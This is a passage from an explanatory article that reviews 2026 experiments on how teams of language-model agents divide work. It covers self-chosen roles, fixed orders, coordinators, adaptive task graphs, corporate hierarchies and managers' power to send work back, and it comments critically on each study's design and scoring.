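The researchers also didn't test a fixed workflow like MetaGPT's. Their centralised orchestrator could change its assignments between rounds, but they didn't include one that had to keep to its first plan, so the results can't show whether being able to change the plan helped.

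The researchers also gave every model the same instructions, without adapting them to the design. This makes the comparison fairer in one sense but may put teams at a disadvantage, because a developer building a real team would spend time on the instructions, as Lin did at Cursor.

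## An experiment in which agents chose their own roles

The researchers at Google and MIT, like most developers described so far, decided in advance how the agents would work together and what each one would do. In March 2026, Victoria Dochkina published an experiment in which agents could choose their own roles. It covered about 25,000 task runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina concluded that developers should give agents "a mission, a protocol, and a capable model" without assigning them roles.

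### Four ways to take up a role

The four main protocols, or sets of rules for dividing a task, differ in the information an agent has when it takes up its role. The table shows each protocol's average score in a pilot. A language model marked the work on criteria such as completeness and combined the marks into a score of up to 1.

| Protocol | What an agent goes by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | the finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
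| Coordinator | the role that one agent has assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Announced intentions | what the others say they are going to do | 0.510 |
| Past records | what agents did on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Suppose four agents have to plan the web shop's move to the new payment provider. In the fixed order, the first might call itself a payments engineer and design the payment module. The second reads the design, sees that it doesn't cover refunds, and finds that the provider can't make partial refunds. The third can then plan a checkout page that asks for consent to a second charge.

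If agents announce their intentions, two may both say they will handle refunds and then both switch to something else. If they see past records instead, all four read the same history and decide at the same moment, so they may well all choose the same job.

The fixed order scored 13% higher than the coordinator and 44% higher than past records. Dochkina also writes that the choice of protocol "explains 44% of quality variation", but the 44% is only the gap between the best and worst protocols. It doesn't measure how much of the variation between runs is due to the protocol.

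A later test used 16 agents and newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The fixed order beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% with all three models. With Claude, the fixed order scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767.

Dochkina thinks the fixed order works best because finished work gives the next agent better information than intentions, which can change; old records, which may not suit the new task; or a coordinator's plan, which depends on one agent's judgment. Dochkina compares the fixed order to a sports draft, in which each team picks a player knowing all the earlier picks.

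This is plausible, but the comparison with the coordinator changes two things, because agents in the fixed order both choose their own roles and see finished work. MetaGPT's agents also see finished work, in the form of documents, but its developers assigned their roles. To find out whether choosing roles freely helps, a researcher would have to keep the order fixed and compare chosen roles with assigned ones.

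### A fixed workflow without job titles

The fixed order is also very different from free negotiation. Each agent gets one turn, so 16 agents finish after 16 turns if every model call returns. The developer sets the order in advance, so this is a fixed workflow, although each agent decides what to do at its step.

It therefore shares the main weakness of fixed workflows. If the agent that plans the checkout page comes before the one that discovers the refund problem, the checkout agent won't get another turn to revise the page. A later agent could redo it, but only if any agents still have a turn left.

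The order also makes the work slow. If a turn takes a minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes, even if their tasks barely depend on one another. Dochkina suggests letting the agents work in batches. Four batches of four would take four minutes, but agents in the same batch couldn't see each other's work.

The protocol based on past records, which Dochkina describes as nearly total autonomy, came last in the pilot. The one based on announced intentions, which most resembles a negotiation, scored hardly any better. If anything, the experiment is evidence against leaving agents to coordinate among themselves.

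### Whether strong models use freedom better

Dochkina tested role choice more directly with eight agents that either had assigned roles or chose their own. With assigned roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574. Free choice raised Claude's score by 3.5%, to 0.594, and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%, to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves and that weaker ones need a rigid structure.

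But in the test with 16 agents, GLM-5 also gained from the fixed order, in which agents still choose their own roles. Apparently GLM-5 can manage without a coordinator if it sees what the other agents have done. Its trouble with free choice may have come less from a general lack of ability than from not having that information.

Dochkina's data on agents that sit out a task are also puzzling. An agent in the fixed order may decline to contribute if it thinks it has nothing to add, which Dochkina treats as a sign of maturity. Claude's agents abstained 8.6% of the time. Dochkina writes that weaker models abstain too much and leave parts of the task undone, yet GLM-5, the main example of a weaker model, abstained only 0.8% of the time.

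A stronger model doesn't always do better when agents have more freedom, either. In *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule ten jobs in a simulated factory. When one agent assigned all the work, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both completed more than nine jobs on average. When local agents could refuse jobs or pass them to their neighbours, Gemini 3 Flash still completed nine, but GPT-5.4, generally the stronger model, completed only about three.

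Dochkina also reports that groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different roles during the experiment. This is the number of distinct role names, so "payments engineer" and "payment integration specialist" would be two roles even if the agents did the same work.

### More agents and harder tasks

A group of 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much as a group of 64, with no measurable difference in quality (p = 0.61). Dochkina presents this as evidence that the system can grow without getting worse. It is also a good reason to keep the group small, and Dochkina advises developers to spend money on better models instead of more agents.

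The difficulty of the task mattered far more. Teams of 32 or 64 agents running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.986 on tasks in a single field and 0.948 on tasks with several phases, but only 0.614 on tasks with conflicting interests. Their marks for completeness fell from 3.93 to 1.66 out of 4. The newer models did no better on such tasks, scoring 0.579 to 0.629 in the fixed order.

The refund problem involves such a conflict. Customers want their money back, the accountant may object to store credit, and the owner wants to avoid paying two providers. In a fixed order, one agent makes the final decision simply because it acts last. It may have little claim to decide, and the agents it overrules can't reply.

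Dochkina found that agents formed deeper hierarchies on these tasks, with an average depth of 1.56, compared with 1.22 on the easiest. Depth here is the length of the longest chain of agents that depend on one another's work, so a deeper hierarchy doesn't necessarily have more levels of authority. For example, the shop's original plan has a chain of four tasks, but none of them involves supervising the others.

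### A coordinator that planned only once

Dochkina's coordinator assigned the roles but didn't review the results and couldn't change its plan. By contrast, the central agent in Google and MIT's comparison had up to five rounds, and Cursor's planners create new tasks when workers report problems. Outperforming a manager that can plan only once is weak evidence against managers in general.

The best evidence that this matters comes from *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*. In its system, LATTE, a lead agent draws up a task graph, and workers propose new tasks when they find more work is needed. The lead accepts or rejects these proposals and can take a task away from a stalled worker. Idle workers can claim any task that is ready.

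The researchers compared LATTE with a version in which nobody could change the graph after planning. Each team had five agents, and tests checked whether their work was correct. On a debugging task, LATTE scored 100% and the fixed version scored 44%. On a task that listed every required function in advance, both scored 40%. Revising the plan therefore seems to help mainly when the work brings surprises.

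Across three tasks, LATTE averaged 79.7%, equal agents 73.9%, a leader that handed out all the work 70.1% and the frozen plan 57.6%. LATTE's lead over the equal agents could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but LATTE used about a third as many tokens as they did.

Scoring by tests also matters. Dochkina's tasks were synthetic, and language models marked all the results. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour longer answers. They also can't discover that a payment provider doesn't make partial refunds, so they could give high marks to a well-written plan that relied on such refunds.

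*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents did much worse when they chose their own work. Teams of up to five agents each had 20 programming subtasks to complete. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent and failed 4 tests along the way. When agents claimed subtasks themselves, the median team worked only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent and failed 19 tests. Agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the code they needed existed.

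The researchers knew all the dependencies, so their assignments were better informed than most managers' would be. Self-chosen work did have one advantage, in that a fast agent could pick up tasks a slow one hadn't reached. This roughly halved the time agents spent waiting for the slowest member of the team.

### OrgAgent: a company that answers questions

The opposite case, that agents should be organised like a company, has its own experiment. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, compared a single agent, a flat team and a hierarchy with three layers:

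```
Governance    chief executive, technology and operating officers
              choose the workers' skills and how much review to use
      ↓
Execution     a drafter writes the answer
              a reviewer and a specialist may help to improve it
      ↓
Compliance    a solutions officer writes the final answer
              a compliance officer checks its format
```

The managers can discuss the plan for up to three rounds. They then choose among a drafter working alone for one round, a drafter and reviewer working for up to three rounds, and a drafter, reviewer and specialist working for up to five rounds. The flat team has the same roles, but all its members except the compliance officer discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

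The researchers used three sets of questions. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, MuSR requires reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The table shows the scores out of 100.

| Questions | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
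| | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The hierarchy came first in seven of the nine comparisons and lost to the flat team in the other two, both on MuSR. It used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team in every comparison, but 4 to 22 times as many as a single agent.

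Part of the hierarchy's lead on SQuAD comes from abstaining on questions that have no answer. It abstained on 19% to 37% of these questions, while flat teams almost never did and single agents never did. If half of the questions had no answer, these abstentions would account for about 18 of the 32 points by which the hierarchy beat the flat team with GPT-OSS-120B, but only about 10 of the 35 with GPT-5 mini.

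The form of the answers may explain much of the rest. On MuSiQue and SQuAD, the score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "1958", an agent that replies "Congress passed it in 1958" gets a third of the marks, because four of its five words are extra. The hierarchy has a solutions officer whose job is to put the final answer into the form the test requires.

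The single agents' scores also suggest a problem with answer format. Guessing would get roughly a third of MuSR's multiple-choice questions right, yet Llama scored only 10%, probably because it often failed to give its choice in the expected format. A single agent followed by one formatting step would have been a useful comparison, and might have closed much of the gap using a fraction of the compute.

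OrgAgent's success doesn't really contradict Dochkina's explanation, because its hierarchy is also an ordered process in which agents see finished work. The drafter works from a completed plan, the reviewer reads a completed draft, and the solutions officer reads the result. The flat team holds a discussion instead. Order worked better than discussion in both experiments, and the findings differ mainly on whether managers should assign the roles.

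### When a manager can send work back

One careful experiment gives reason to doubt that Dochkina's coordinator would have done better with the power to reject work. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams use product listings and customer reviews to write reports on 43 gaming laptops. In each team, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked in a fixed order. Each laptop got two reports, from teams with the same models in the same roles. In one team the manager could only comment, and in the other it could order up to two revisions.

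The teams whose managers could not order revisions did slightly better. Five language models rated the usefulness of their reports at 4.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.62 for the other teams, which used 51.5% more tokens. Two people who compared 20 of the pairs of reports had no clear preference.

The writers' first drafts were much the same in both kinds of team. When a manager sent a report back, the writer complied by adding qualifications rather than rethinking the analysis, and typically kept 88% of the text. As a result, the final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could".

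Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's power to reject work is useful when the manager can verify something, and harmful when it can only give an opinion. They think this explains why OrgAgent's hierarchy did well, since its questions have short answers that a reviewer can check. Their own experiment supports only the claim about opinions. In 85 of the 86 reports, the technical specifications from the product listing were completely correct, so checking them gave the managers almost nothing to fix.
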